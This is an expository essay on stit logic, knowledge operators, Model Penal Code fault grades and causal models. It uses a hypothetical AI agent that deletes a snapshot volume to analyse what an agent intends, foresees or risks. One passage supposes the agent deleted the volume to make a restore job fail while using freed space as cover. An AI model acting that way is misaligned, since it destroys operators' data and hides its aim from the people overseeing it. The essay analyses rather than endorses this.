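# Stit logic and what an AI agent knowingly brings about

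## Intended, foreseen or risked: the question and the ideas it needs

Stit logic is a family of formal logics for reasoning about agents and their choices. The name abbreviates "seeing to it that", and the central formula, [a]φ, reads "agent a sees to it that φ", which means roughly that a's choice guarantees that φ is true. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the idea in 1988 as a standard form for sentences about action, and John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) built an account of obligation on it. Later logicians added operators for knowledge and intention, which make it possible to distinguish between what an agent did, what it knew it was doing and what it was trying to do.

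A small case shows why it is useful to distinguish these. An AI agent a maintains a company's servers and must free 200 GB of disk space. It can delete a snapshot volume, which holds saved copies of earlier data (D), delete old log files (L), or ask a human operator and wait (W). At the same moment, a separate program, the scheduler b, either starts a restore job that rebuilds data from the snapshots (R) or stays idle (N). The two choose independently, so any option of a can occur with any option of b. Let f mean that space is freed, s that the snapshots are lost, and j that a restore job fails, all at the next step. Their choices can combine in six ways, and the first is the one that happened.

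| History | a's choice | b's choice | f: space freed | s: snapshots lost | j: restore job fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR (actual) | delete snapshot volume | start restore | yes | yes | yes |
| DN | delete snapshot volume | stay idle | yes | yes | no |
| LR | delete old logs | start restore | yes | no | no |
| LN | delete old logs | stay idle | yes | no | no |
| WR | ask and wait | start restore | no | no | no |
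| WN | ask and wait | stay idle | no | no | no |

Which of f, s and j did a intend, which did it merely foresee, and which did it only risk? The same row of the table fits quite different stories, and the disk looks the same afterwards in all of them. The most natural guess is that a deleted the volume to bring about f, knew that s would come with it, and took a chance on j. But a may have mistaken the volume for scratch space and had no idea that it held any snapshots. Or it may have read the scheduler's queue and wanted the restore job to fail, with the freed space as a convenient cover.

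The table does give one reason for suspicion, since L was available and would have freed the space without doing harm. An agent that passes over a harmless option may be after the harm. It may equally not have known about the harm, or have picked the faster command, so the choice of D over L is some evidence about a's aims but far from proof.

The line between intending and foreseeing is the harder one to draw formally. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) points out that agents do not intend all the side effects they foresee, let alone the ones they fail to foresee. A logic is therefore wrong if it implies that an agent who intends f and knows that s accompanies f must also intend s.

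Courts have long asked such questions about people, and the REINS project (2014), a research programme on responsible intelligent systems, asked them about machines. The project was concerned that people who delegate to intelligent devices lose track of their own legal and moral liabilities, and it held that only human operators and designers can ultimately be responsible for what an autonomous system does. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project's closing account, attributed the danger to people overestimating AI and so giving it responsibilities it cannot handle. That diagnosis is partly out of date, since AI agents now run long chains of commands on live systems without a person approving each one. An operator who finds the snapshots gone still has to work out what kind of failure it was, because a mistaken belief about the volume needs a different fix from a willingness to destroy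 data.

### Moments, histories and what is settled

Stit logic uses a picture of time that Saul Kripke sketched in a letter to Arthur Prior in 1958 and that Prior developed in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which a tree is a set of moments ordered by the relation "earlier than". No moment is earlier than itself, and if one moment is earlier than a second and the second is earlier than a third, the first is earlier than the third. The tree is also connected, meaning that for any two distinct moments, either one precedes the other or some moment precedes both. If two different moments both precede a third, one of the two precedes the other. This condition, called "no backward branching", allows paths to divide towards the future but not towards the past. A history is a chain of moments in the tree that can't be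 extended, and it represents one complete way the world could unfold.

Let m be the moment at which a and b choose. Each row of the table represents a bundle of histories through m that share the next step and divide later. Since f, s and j concern only the next step, we can treat each row as a single history.

A moment is an idealisation, an instantaneous slice of the entire world. Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu called the idea Newtonian but still thought it a worthwhile approximation. The approximation is slightly noticeable with two programs on two machines, where saying that a and b choose "at the same moment" means only that neither choice can depend on the other.

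Space will be freed on four of the histories but not on the other two, so the moment m alone does not settle whether "space will be freed" is true. Stit logics therefore evaluate a sentence at a moment and a history together. At m/DR, the moment m taken with the history DR, f is true, while at m/WR it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that a person who says today "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" cannot select the history on which to assess the claim, because several are still open. Someone who judges an action afterwards mostly avoids this difficulty, because events have by then determined the row.

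Necessity comes next. The formula □φ, "φ is settled", is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ that passes through m. Its counterpart ◇φ, "φ is possible", needs only one such history. In the example:

- □f is false at m, since a could wait and leave the disk full.
- □(j → s), "if the restore job fails, the snapshots are lost", is true at m, because j occurs only on DR and s occurs there too.
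- □(s → f) is true at m as well: no open history loses the snapshots without freeing space.
- ◇j is true at m whichever history is actual, even one on which a waits.

What is settled changes with time. One step after m, on the history DR, the snapshots have already been lost and no later choice can undo that. Prior thought philosophers too seldom asked *when* something could have happened, and anyone judging a must ask it. The alternatives that count are those open at m. Fewer remain by the next morning, when the operator reads the records.

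### Knowledge as what an agent cannot tell apart

The tree represents which futures are open, but not what the agent knows. Suppose a timer had fixed the scheduler's choice an hour before m. The restore job would then be settled, and only DR, LR and WR would pass through m. But if agent a had no access to the timer, it would be as ignorant as before.

Logicians represent ignorance with a separate device, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains it with a woman called Zoe, who cannot see her yard but has acute hearing. There may be a hen in the yard, and there may be a dog, which gives four possible situations. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out both situations without a hen, but she cannot tell "hen and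 no dog" from "hen and dog". She therefore knows that there is a hen, which is true in both remaining situations, but not that there is no dog, which is true in only one of them.

K_a φ, read "a knows that φ", is true in a situation when φ is true in every situation that a cannot tell apart from it. No agent can tell a situation apart from itself, so whatever an agent knows is true. Knowledge in this sense is also very demanding, because a does not know that φ if φ is false in even one indistinguishable situation.

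In stit logic the situations are moment-history pairs. Broersen (2010) explains in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea* that they have to be, because two histories through the same moment can differ in what the agent is doing. If uncertainty ranged over moments alone, no formula could express that an agent knows what it is actually doing.

Suppose that a has read the volume's label and chosen D, but cannot see the scheduler's queue. The pairs it cannot tell apart are m/DR and m/DN. Both f and s are true at both pairs, so K_a f and K_a s are true at m/DR. But j is true only at m/DR, so a does not know whether the job will fail. If the label were ambiguous, there would be another moment m′ at which the volume holds only temporary files and deleting it loses nothing. If a could not tell m from m′, K_a s would be false at m/DR, although the snapshots would still be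 lost.

For a program, we can take "cannot tell apart" to mean that its inputs and stored state are the same in both situations. The operator K_a does not represent whether the program used a difference that its inputs did contain.

### The grades of fault

Criminal lawyers call the mental side of an offence mens rea, or "guilty mind". The US *Model Penal Code*, written for American states to draw on, defines four grades of it in section 2.02 and provides in section 2.05 for offences that require none of them. The middle column gives the Code's test where the element is a result of conduct, and the right-hand column applies that test to the loss of the snapshots.

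| Grade | Test for a result | What it would mean for s |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the actor's "conscious object" | a deletes the volume in order to destroy the snapshots |
| Knowingly | The actor is aware that the result is "practically certain" | a wants the space, having read that the snapshots are on the volume |
| Recklessly | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding person | a has seen a warning that the volume may hold snapshots, and deletes it unchecked |
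| Negligently | The actor should be aware of such a risk, and the failure to perceive it grossly deviates from a reasonable person's care | a never considers the matter, where any careful operator would have |
| Absolute (strict) liability | None | the loss is enough |

"Intended", "foreseen" and "risked" correspond to the top three rows. Negligence is fault for what the agent should have foreseen but did not. The Code defines "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and does not list software. Its grades are therefore useful here as careful definitions, not as a charge against a.

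The Code grades the actor's state of mind separately for each material element of an offence, so one deletion can be purposeful as to one element and reckless as to another. The natural guess about a requires exactly this. The grades are also ordered, so proof of knowledge or purpose is enough where the law requires recklessness, and proof of purpose is enough where it requires knowledge. This rule about proof does not imply that whoever has a purpose also has knowledge. An agent can delete a volume in the hope that it holds the snapshots without being certain that it does.

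Broersen orders the grades by the excuses they leave open. If an offence requires purpose, "I had no bad intentions" is an excuse. If it requires only knowledge, that excuse fails, but "I did not know what I was doing" still works. Recklessness also rules out the excuse of having been unsure of the outcome, negligence rules out even having overlooked it, and strict liability rules out any appeal to one's state of mind. His 2010 logic covers all of these except purpose, which he left for later research.

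In his paraphrase of the grades, Broersen writes that a person acts knowingly when "certain" of the result, but the Code's wording is "practically certain". Suppose the delete command fails silently once in a million runs. There is then a history, indistinguishable to a from the actual one, on which a issues the command and the snapshots survive. So a does not know that s under the definition of K_a, but it acted knowingly under the Code's test. The Code requires even less for the existence of a fact than for a result. Awareness of a high probability is enough, unless the actor actually believes the fact does not exist. The knowledge operator is stricter than either legal standard, so anyone who uses it to reach verdicts has to decide which remote possibilities to leave out of the model.

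### Causal, informational and motivational responsibility

Broersen drew a coarser division from his analysis of mens rea, and later stit logics of responsibility have adopted it. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) names three categories. Causal responsibility concerns who the material author of an outcome is, informational responsibility whether that agent acted consciously in bringing it about, and motivational responsibility whether the agent acted intentionally. All three look backward, as a judge does in finding out who did the killing. They do not by themselves settle blame, which also requires a body of rules about what the agent ought to have done. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) counts computer programs and robots among the agents, assuming that they are goal-directed and that mental states accompany what they do. The logic cannot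 be used to determine whether an AI system meets that description.

On the natural guess about a, the answers for f are all yes, and the answers for s are yes, yes and no. For the restore job, even authorship is in doubt. The job would not have failed if a had chosen L or W, but deleting the volume did not guarantee the failure, since the scheduler could have stayed idle. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give each category an active form, for contributions, and a passive form, for omissions, in which the outcome occurs and the agent refrained from preventing it. In the passive causal form, a is responsible for j, and so is the scheduler, which could have prevented the failure by not starting the job.

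The definitions differ slightly between papers. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, defines a motivationally responsible agent as one that acted both knowingly and intentionally. The 2022 paper requires only the intention, and explicitly allows for an agent that intentionally brought something about without being aware of having done so. The agent that deletes an unlabelled volume hoping to destroy the snapshots brought about s and wanted s, but did not know that s would follow. It is therefore motivationally responsible under the 2022 definition but not under the 2023 one. The Code gives the same result as the 2022 definition. Causing the loss was the agent's conscious object, and section 2.02 is satisfied as to the circumstance that the volume held the snapshots if the actor "believes or hopes" that it exists.

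## What an agent's choice guarantees

An agent cannot have destroyed the snapshots knowingly or on purpose unless it destroyed them, so causal responsibility comes first. Causal responsibility depends partly on what the agent's choice guaranteed. Stit logic defines "guarantee" exactly by adding the agents' choices to the tree of moments and histories.

### Choices as sets of histories

A stit frame consists of a tree of moments, a set of agents and a function that gives each agent's choices at each moment. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, treat a choice as a set of histories. An agent's choices at a moment form a partition, which means that none of them is empty and every history through the moment belongs to exactly one. In the example, the choices at m are:

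- for a: D = {DR, DN}, L = {LR, LN} and W = {WR, WN}
- for b: R = {DR, LR, WR} and N = {DN, LN, WN}

These sets represent an action only by the futures it leaves open. By choosing D, a rules out four of the six histories but does not pick between DR and DN, because that is up to b. Waiting is also a choice. An agent with no options at a moment has a single choice, which contains every open history. Each history belongs to exactly one of a's choices, so the actual history also determines a's actual choice, which at m/DR is {DR, DN}.

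Frames also obey a condition called "no choice between undivided histories", which requires two histories that still share a moment after m to belong to the same choice at m. Suppose that one step after m, a either writes a report of the deletion or keeps silent. DR then divides in two, but only at that later moment. At m, a may already plan to write the report, but it cannot yet choose deletion with a report over deletion without one.

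Independence of agents requires every combination of choices to be possible, meaning that if we take one choice from each agent, the sets must have at least one history in common. In the example, a has three choices and b has two, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, and each contains one history.

Real systems often break this rule. A lock that blocks deletion during a restore would remove DR from the table, and the choices D and R would no longer overlap. *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot 2021) gives a similar case, in which either of two agents can move but not both at once. Sergot considers independence a technical requirement that logicians can easily avoid, but also cites two philosophical reasons for it. Xu held that an option is a real alternative only if taking it is entirely up to the agent. Belnap and Perloff held that one agent's options can depend on another's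 choice only if that choice lies in the causal past of those options. On their view, a model of the lock needs two moments, one when a program takes the lock and a later one when the other program has fewer options.

Researchers can also derive frames from a machine's own decision model. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a translation of Markov decision processes into stit models to check whether a trained agent complies with obligations written in stit logic. A Markov decision process describes an agent's states, its actions and the probabilities of what follows.

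### The basic and the deliberative operator

The basic operator is [a], and [a]φ is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the choice that a makes on h. For □φ to be true at m/h, φ must be true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m. The basic operator is called the Chellas stit after Brian Chellas. His *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* compares Belnap and Perloff's theory with an early proposal of his own. Balbiani and colleagues point out that Chellas defined his original operator without independence of agents.

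At m/DR, a's choice is {DR, DN}. Space is freed and the snapshots are lost on both histories, so [a]f and [a]s are true. The restore job fails on DR but not on DN, where scheduler b stays idle, so [a]j is false. The scheduler does not guarantee the failure either, because its choice is {DR, LR, WR} and the job succeeds on LR and WR. The two choices guarantee j only together, because DR is the only history in both. Operators for groups of agents can express this.

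The basic operator has the odd consequence that an agent sees to everything that is already settled. If φ is settled, it is true on every open history and therefore on every history in a's choice, so [a]φ is true whatever a does. For example, a sees to it at m that 2 + 2 = 4. *Session 9*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, explains the objection that the agent had no real choice if circumstances already made the outcome inevitable.

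The deliberative stit, written [a]ᵈφ, removes these cases. It is defined as [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ, which means that a's choice guarantees φ and φ is false on at least one open history. Franz von Kutschera and Horty arrived at the operator independently, and Horty and Belnap studied it at length in *The deliberative stit* (1995). The basic operator can also be defined from the deliberative one, because [a]φ is equivalent to [a]ᵈφ ∨ □φ. The table compares the operators at m/DR.

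| φ | □φ | [a]φ | [a]ᵈφ | [b]φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: space is freed | no | yes | yes | no |
| s: the snapshots are lost | no | yes | yes | no |
| j: the restore job fails | no | no | no | no |
| s → f: if the snapshots are lost, space is freed | yes | yes | no | yes |

The rows for f and s are identical, whichever of the two a intended. But the operators distinguish both from j, which a's choice left open.

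The extra condition in the deliberative stit is fairly weak. It implies that a had another choice that would not have guaranteed φ, but not that a could have ruled φ out. This distinction will matter when two agents each do enough to produce the same result.

### Axioms

Ming Xu found axioms from which one can prove exactly those formulas of the basic logic that are true in every stit frame. For two agents, the axioms amount to the following, together with the first three principles restated for □.

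| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| [a](φ → ψ) → ([a]φ → [a]ψ) | If a guarantees that φ implies ψ, and guarantees φ, then a guarantees ψ |
| [a]φ → φ | Whatever a sees to is true |
| ¬[a]φ → [a]¬[a]φ | If a does not see to φ, its choice guarantees that it does not |
| □φ → [a]φ | Every agent sees to whatever is settled |
| (◇[a]φ ∧ ◇[b]ψ) → ◇([a]φ ∧ [b]ψ) | If a could see to φ and b could see to ψ, both could happen together |

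The last axiom expresses independence. The logic also has two rules of proof: ψ follows from φ and φ → ψ, and if φ is provable, so is □φ.

The first and fourth axioms imply that an agent guarantees every settled consequence of what it guarantees. For example, □(s → f) is true at m, so [a]s implies [a]f there. This principle is reasonable for guarantees but would be wrong for intentions. Under the deliberative stit, however, an agent can see to a conjunction without seeing to each part of it. At m/DR, [a]ᵈ(s ∧ (s → f)) is true, but [a]ᵈ(s → f) is false because s → f is settled.

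Balbiani and colleagues showed that with two or more agents, □φ is equivalent to [b][a]φ. In the table of histories, varying a's choice from DR while b's stays fixed reaches DR, LR and WR. Varying b's choice from each of those while a's stays fixed then reaches every row. So "b sees to it that a sees to it that φ" is true only if φ was settled.

So no agent can deliberatively see to it that another agent deliberatively sees to something at the same moment. A scheduler that makes agent a delete a volume must have acted earlier, for example by sending an instruction that left agent a with only one option.

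### Refraining and omissions

[a]φ can be false even when a has not omitted anything. The scheduler does not see to it that the volume disappears, but this is not an omission, because it had no option to delete the volume. Belnap and Perloff therefore analysed refraining as something an agent sees to. On their analysis, a refrains from seeing to φ when a sees to it that a does not see to φ, which is written [a]ᵈ¬[a]ᵈφ with the deliberative operator.

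The formula reduces to something simpler. Whether a deliberatively sees to φ depends only on which choice a makes, so if it does not, its choice guarantees that it does not. The outer operator then adds only that this was not settled. Refraining is therefore equivalent to

¬[a]ᵈφ ∧ ◇[a]ᵈφ

or, in words, a does not see to φ but could have. On LR, a refrains from seeing to the loss of the snapshots. On WR it refrains from freeing space as well. The scheduler refrains from neither, since neither was in its power. It also follows that refraining from refraining is doing: an agent that could have held back and did not has seen to φ.

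An omission in the ordinary sense is a failure to prevent something. The restore job fails on DR, and a had two choices, L and W, that would have guaranteed ¬j. So the formula j ∧ ¬[a]ᵈ¬j ∧ ◇[a]ᵈ¬j is true at m/DR, meaning that the job failed and a refrained from seeing to it that it did not fail. The formula expresses the passive form of causal responsibility, and it is also true with b in place of a. Agent a was deleting a volume at the time, which shows that a program can omit one thing by actively doing another.

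### Outcomes that take more than one step

So far the choice and its result have been one step apart. Belnap and Perloff, in *In the realm of agents* (1993), remark that the deliberative stit in effect identifies the moment of outcome with the moment of choice. Their earlier operator, the achievement stit, separates the two moments. It is evaluated at the moment of the outcome and refers back to the moment at which the agent secured it.

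The truth condition needs a clock, so that one can compare what is true at the same time on different histories. Agent a has achieved φ at a moment n if there is an earlier moment w, called the witness, that meets two requirements:

- φ is settled at clock time n on every history that a's choice at w left open.
- φ is not settled at that clock time on at least one other history through w.

The deliberative and achievement stits give different results in a two-step variant of the example. At m, a either orders the volume's deletion, which takes effect two steps later and cannot be recalled, or deletes old logs. At the next moment, m₁, a either writes a report or keeps silent. At m₂ the snapshots are gone (g). By the deliberative stit, a does not see to the loss at m₁, when it is already settled, or at m₂, when it has already happened. But the achievement stit is true at m₂, with m as its witness,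 because the order left open only histories on which the snapshots are gone at that time, while deleting the logs would have kept them. The moment m₁ fails the second requirement, because no history through it preserves the snapshots.

This suits a run of several hundred commands, in which a person usually discovers the damage first and then has to find the command responsible. Testing the deliberative stit at each earlier moment, with "the snapshots will be gone at m₂" as the outcome, would give the same answer, but the achievement stit builds that search into the operator. There is never more than one witness. If m is a witness, the outcome is certain on all the histories in a's choice at m. Every history through a later moment on the actual path belongs to that choice, because histories that divide only after m cannot belong to different choices at m. The outcome is therefore already certain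 at every later moment, so none of them can meet the second requirement.

The witness depends, however, on who can recall the order at m₁. If a can, then ordering the deletion at m does not guarantee the loss, and the witness is m₁, where a lets the order stand. If only a human operator can, the order at m still does not guarantee the loss, and at m₁ the loss is no longer up to a. There is then no witness for a, but there is one for the operator, who secured the loss by not recalling the order. Under the achievement stit, the last agent who could have stopped the outcome therefore counts as having brought about all of it. That is a poor verdict on its own for an AI agent with a human supervisor, so the analysis also needs a test of whether the agent's order made a difference.

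Broersen's next-step stit takes a middle course. We can write it as [a]ˣφ, which is true at m/h when φ is true at the next moment on every history in a's choice. Effects always arrive one step later, which matches how computer scientists usually model programs. Broersen also argued in 2009 that acting takes time because it involves effort or process. The letters f, s and j already refer to the next step, whereas g means "the snapshots are gone now". At m the snapshots still exist, so [a]g is false there, but in the original one-step example [a]ˣg is true on DR and means the same as [a]s.

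The axiom [a]φ → φ is not valid in this logic, because an agent can see to it that the snapshots are gone at the next moment while they still exist now. The logic instead validates [a]ˣφ → X□φ, where Xφ means that φ is true at the next moment. Whatever a sees to will therefore be settled one step later. The 2009 version of the logic defined X as whatever all the agents jointly see to. Broersen withdrew that definition in 2010 because it implied that everything true at the next moment was settled there. Only one history would then pass through each later moment, and no agent would have any real choice after the first step. In the corrected version X is a primitive operator, so the logic can describe a run of many steps.

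### When the effect is only likely

All four operators require the outcome to be certain given the agent's choice. Suppose the delete command works 99 times in 100 and otherwise leaves the volume intact. The choice D then contains a history on which the snapshots survive, so [a]s is false even on the histories where they are lost. It would also be false if the command worked only once in 100 times. Sergot gives the example of an agent who throws a precious vase out of a window. The vase might not have broken, but it does. Under the stit definitions, nobody saw to it that the vase broke.

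One response is to leave the rare failure out of the model, as one might do for knowledge. That is harmless for a one-in-a-million fault but hard to defend at one in ten. Probabilities are the natural addition, but Sergot proposes a test that doesn't need them. If φ happened, and a could have chosen so that φ was certain not to happen given the other agents' choices, then a bears a kind of responsibility for φ. The thrower meets these conditions, since keeping hold of the vase would have kept it whole. So does a in the case of the unreliable command, because deleting the logs would certainly have spared the snapshots.

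The test also applies to the restore job. If we hold b's restore fixed, a could have chosen L and the job would have succeeded. If we hold a's deletion fixed, b could have stayed idle. Both agents are therefore responsible for j in Sergot's sense, though neither guaranteed it.

### Guaranteeing and causing

Sergot's test resembles the "but-for" test for causation, in which lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened but for what this person did. Such questions can also be formalized with causal models instead of stit frames. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, this is currently the most popular way of relating causation to what would have happened otherwise. A causal model consists of variables and equations stating how they depend on each other. To find out what would have happened, one intervenes on a variable by setting it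 directly to a new value, then recomputes whatever depends on it.

The example can be modeled with one variable for each program's action and one for each outcome. Under the equations, the snapshots are lost exactly when a deletes the volume, and the job fails exactly when a deletes the volume and b starts a restore. Setting a's action to L makes the job succeed, so a's deletion was a but-for cause of the failure. b's restore was also a but-for cause, because the job succeeds if b's action is set to "stay idle" instead.

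*Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, develops a definition of actual cause for cases that the but-for test handles badly. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) uses a later version with three conditions. First, the cause and the effect both occurred. Second, some other setting of the cause would have removed the effect, possibly with other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions. A but-for cause is one that meets the second condition with no other variables held fixed.

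An agent's choice can guarantee an outcome without being a but-for cause of it, and the reverse is also possible. In another of Sergot's cases, either of two buttons is enough to detonate a bomb, and two agents each press one at the same time. Each agent deliberatively sees to the explosion, because each agent's choice guarantees it and it was not already settled, since both could have held back. But neither press is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough. Under the three conditions, the two presses together are the cause and each is only part of it.

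| Case | Does a guarantee the outcome? | Is a's action a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots lost, reliable command | yes | yes |
| Snapshots lost, command that works 99% of the time | no | yes |
| Restore job fails | no | yes |
| Bomb explodes, both buttons pressed | yes | no |

In the second row, the causal model needs an extra variable for whether the command works on this occasion. Once its actual value is fixed, the equations determine everything else, and the snapshots would have been saved if a had acted differently. This result applies only to that occasion. The model does not give the probability of the loss at the time a acted, which is needed to judge whether the act was reckless.

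Stit frames also have no arrows from one agent's action to another's. Sergot gives the example of a person who may jump from a building and an onlooker who screams only if the person jumps. If a model puts the jump and the scream at one moment, every history with a scream also has a fatal jump, so the scream "guarantees" the death. Likewise, a monitoring program that sends an alert whenever a volume is deleted would see to the loss of the snapshots. Such a model violates independence. Splitting it into two moments works better, because the loss is then already settled when the program sends the alert. A model built from records of several programs must therefore put their actions in the right order. Sergot warns that finer timing doesn't always solve the problem, since people sometimes have good reason to treat a sequence of actions as simultaneous.

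A single step also does not represent how a choice leads to its result. *Deviant Causal Chains in XSTIT Logic*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, examined cases in which an agent's beliefs and desires cause an outcome in the wrong way, for instance by accident. It concluded that next-step stit logic cannot model these cases within one step.

Kerkhove and colleagues come close to translating between the two approaches. They turn a causal model into a concurrent game structure, a graph in which the agents' combined moves lead from one state to the next. They prove that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to avoid it, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. For other actual causes, the result requires knowing in advance which variables to hold fixed. The method covers only deterministic models without circular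 dependencies, and it builds a separate structure for each set of background circumstances.

The proviso about everyone else differs from Sergot's, as an example from Kerkhove and colleagues shows. A car with a distracted driver approaches an obstacle. A detector signals the obstacle and a driving assistant brakes. Without the signal, the assistant would not have braked and the car would have crashed, so the signal is a but-for cause of the car avoiding a collision. But Sergot's test holds the assistant's braking fixed, so under that test the detector makes no difference. Sergot considers holding fixed only those actions that do not depend on the agent in question, but he notes that this does not fit the stit semantics.

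Concurrent game structures are closely related to stit frames, but the theorem does not translate causal models into stit logic itself. *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, another Utrecht thesis, worked on that translation and noted that few people had studied how the two are related. For now, an analyst of the failed restore job has to ask separately whether a's deletion guaranteed the failure and whether the job would have succeeded without the deletion.

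## What it means to do something knowingly

An agent that deleted the volume after reading its contents and one that mistook it for scratch space both saw to the loss of the snapshots, so the deliberative stit does not distinguish them. Broersen distinguishes them by putting the knowledge operator in front of the stit operator. The formula K_a[a]φ means that a knows that its present choice guarantees φ, which he calls "knowingly doing".

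### Knowledge of one's own choice

The formula is useful only because we have defined uncertainty over pairs of a moment and a history. Many logics of knowledge and time define it over states instead, which correspond to moments in a stit tree. If we did the same, an agent a that could tell m apart from every other moment still could not tell apart the six histories through m, so K_aφ would be true only if φ were true on all six. On DR, a would free the space without knowing it, because for all it knew it might be waiting. No agent could ever know that it deliberatively sees to anything. For K_a[a]ᵈφ to be true, [a]ᵈφ would have to be true on every history through m. Then φ would also be true on all of them and therefore settled, which the deliberative stit rules out.

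Using pairs avoids this problem. To evaluate K_a[a]φ at m/DR, we take each pair that a cannot tell apart from m/DR, find the choice that a makes there, and check φ on every history in that choice. The formula is true only if φ holds on all of these histories.

In the informed case, a has read what the volume holds but cannot see the scheduler's queue, so it cannot tell m/DR from m/DN. Its choice at both pairs is D, which guarantees f and s, so K_a[a]f and K_a[a]s are true. But K_a[a]j is false, because no restore job starts on DN and so none fails.

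In the uninformed case, the label is ambiguous, so a also cannot rule out the moment m′, at which it has the same options but deleting the volume only frees space. We can mark the histories through m′ with a prime. Once a chooses deletion, it cannot tell four pairs apart:

| Pair | [a]f | [a]s |
|---|---|---|
| m/DR (actual) | true | true |
| m/DN | true | true |
| m′/DR′ | true | false |
| m′/DN′ | true | false |

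K_a[a]f is therefore true and K_a[a]s is false, although [a]s is true at the actual pair. With a single command, agent a knowingly frees space and unknowingly destroys the snapshots. Broersen thinks people do far more things unknowingly than knowingly. Someone who knowingly sends an email also brings about many consequences they are unaware of.

His human parallel to the uninformed case is a train passenger who carries a deadly contagious disease without knowing it, sits down next to someone, and fatally infects that person. The passenger could have sat elsewhere, so the deliberative stit is true of him. But he cannot tell the actual situation from one in which he is healthy and choosing the same seat harms nobody, so he did not knowingly infect anyone.

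Broersen concludes that the passenger has not even committed a guilty act (*actus reus*), because what he did was not voluntary. This seems to misclassify the passenger's ignorance. The *Model Penal Code* counts as involuntary a reflex or convulsion, a movement during sleep or unconsciousness, conduct under hypnosis, and any other movement that does not come from the actor's effort or determination. Taking a seat is none of these, so under the Code the passenger's ignorance bears on his state of mind rather than on whether he acted voluntarily. The difference matters for strict liability, because if an act were voluntary only when the agent knew its outcome, even offences that require no mental state would require knowledge.

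Another of Broersen's cases involves knowledge without a choice. A man thrown off a high building survives by landing on a bystander, who dies. The man knows that he is crashing into someone, and K_a[a]φ is true of him because the basic stit operator includes settled outcomes. To exclude him, the formula needs a further condition, and Broersen offers two versions:

- K_a[a]φ ∧ K_a¬□φ: the agent also knows that the outcome was not settled.
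- K_a[a]φ ∧ ¬K_a□φ: the agent only has to lack knowledge that the outcome was settled.

If a has read the volume's contents but cannot rule out that a retention policy is about to wipe the volume anyway, only the second formula is true. That formula seems better for judging fault, because suspecting that the damage would happen anyway is a poor excuse for causing it. But it can also be true when the policy really was about to wipe the volume, so we should require [a]ᵈφ as well.

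### Three principles about knowledge and action

Broersen proposed three principles that restrict how an agent's knowledge relates to its choices, which nothing so far has done. They were axioms in the 2009 version of his logic, but in 2010 he presented them as properties that a modeller can choose to add. In the first and third rows of the table, φ is a statement about the next step, like f, s and j.

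| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Own-action condition | K_aφ → K_a[a]φ | If a knows that φ will be true, it knows that its own choice guarantees φ |
| Recall of effects | K_a[a]ˣφ → XK_aφ | If a knowingly brings φ about, it knows at the next moment that φ is true |
| Uniformity of available actions | ◇K_a[a]φ → K_a◇[a]φ | If a could knowingly see to φ, it knows that it has a choice that guarantees φ |

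The own-action condition is equivalent to requiring of the model that if a cannot rule out one history in a choice, it cannot rule out any other history in that choice. In the example, an agent that cannot rule out m/DR cannot rule out m/DN either. To see why the formula follows, suppose that K_aφ is true. Then φ is true at every pair that a cannot rule out. Those pairs include all of each choice that a may be making, so each of those choices guarantees φ. The converse also holds, because whatever a guarantees is true. Under this condition, knowing what will happen next is the same as knowing that one is bringing it about.

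Broersen derives the condition from the assumption that agents do not know what others are choosing at the same moment. Independence means that every choice of b overlaps with every choice of a. If a knew that b was starting the restore, a could rule out DN and would know more about the next step than its own choice guarantees.

The second principle, recall of effects, means that if agent a knowingly deletes the snapshots, it knows one step later that they are gone. Broersen claims this only for idealised agents that do not forget. An AI agent can easily fail to meet this condition, because if it restarts after the deletion without its earlier inputs, it may be unable to tell that the snapshots ever existed. That later ignorance does not affect whether K_a[a]s was true at m.

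Uniformity comes from game theory, where a player must have the same named options in all the situations it cannot tell apart. Choices in stit logic have no names, so Broersen states the principle in terms of what the agent can guarantee. He considers it absurd for an agent to knowingly see to φ while thinking it possible that none of its options would ensure φ.

Uncertain permissions can produce this result. Suppose that a does not know whether it may delete volumes, and let m″ be a moment at which it may not, so that only L and W are available. While a deletes logs, it cannot tell m from m″. If it chose D at m, it would know that it was deleting the volume, because D is not available at m″. So ◇K_a[a]s is true at m/LR, but K_a◇[a]s is false there because no choice at m″ destroys the snapshots.

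The difficulty disappears if we describe the option as issuing the delete command, which a can do at both moments, although the system refuses the command at m″. Under this description, an agent that issues the command does not know that it is destroying anything, so ◇K_a[a]s is false and the principle holds. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, argue that logicians need knowledge operators to distinguish between choosing, acting and failing; an agent whose command is refused has chosen and failed.

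### Ability and action types

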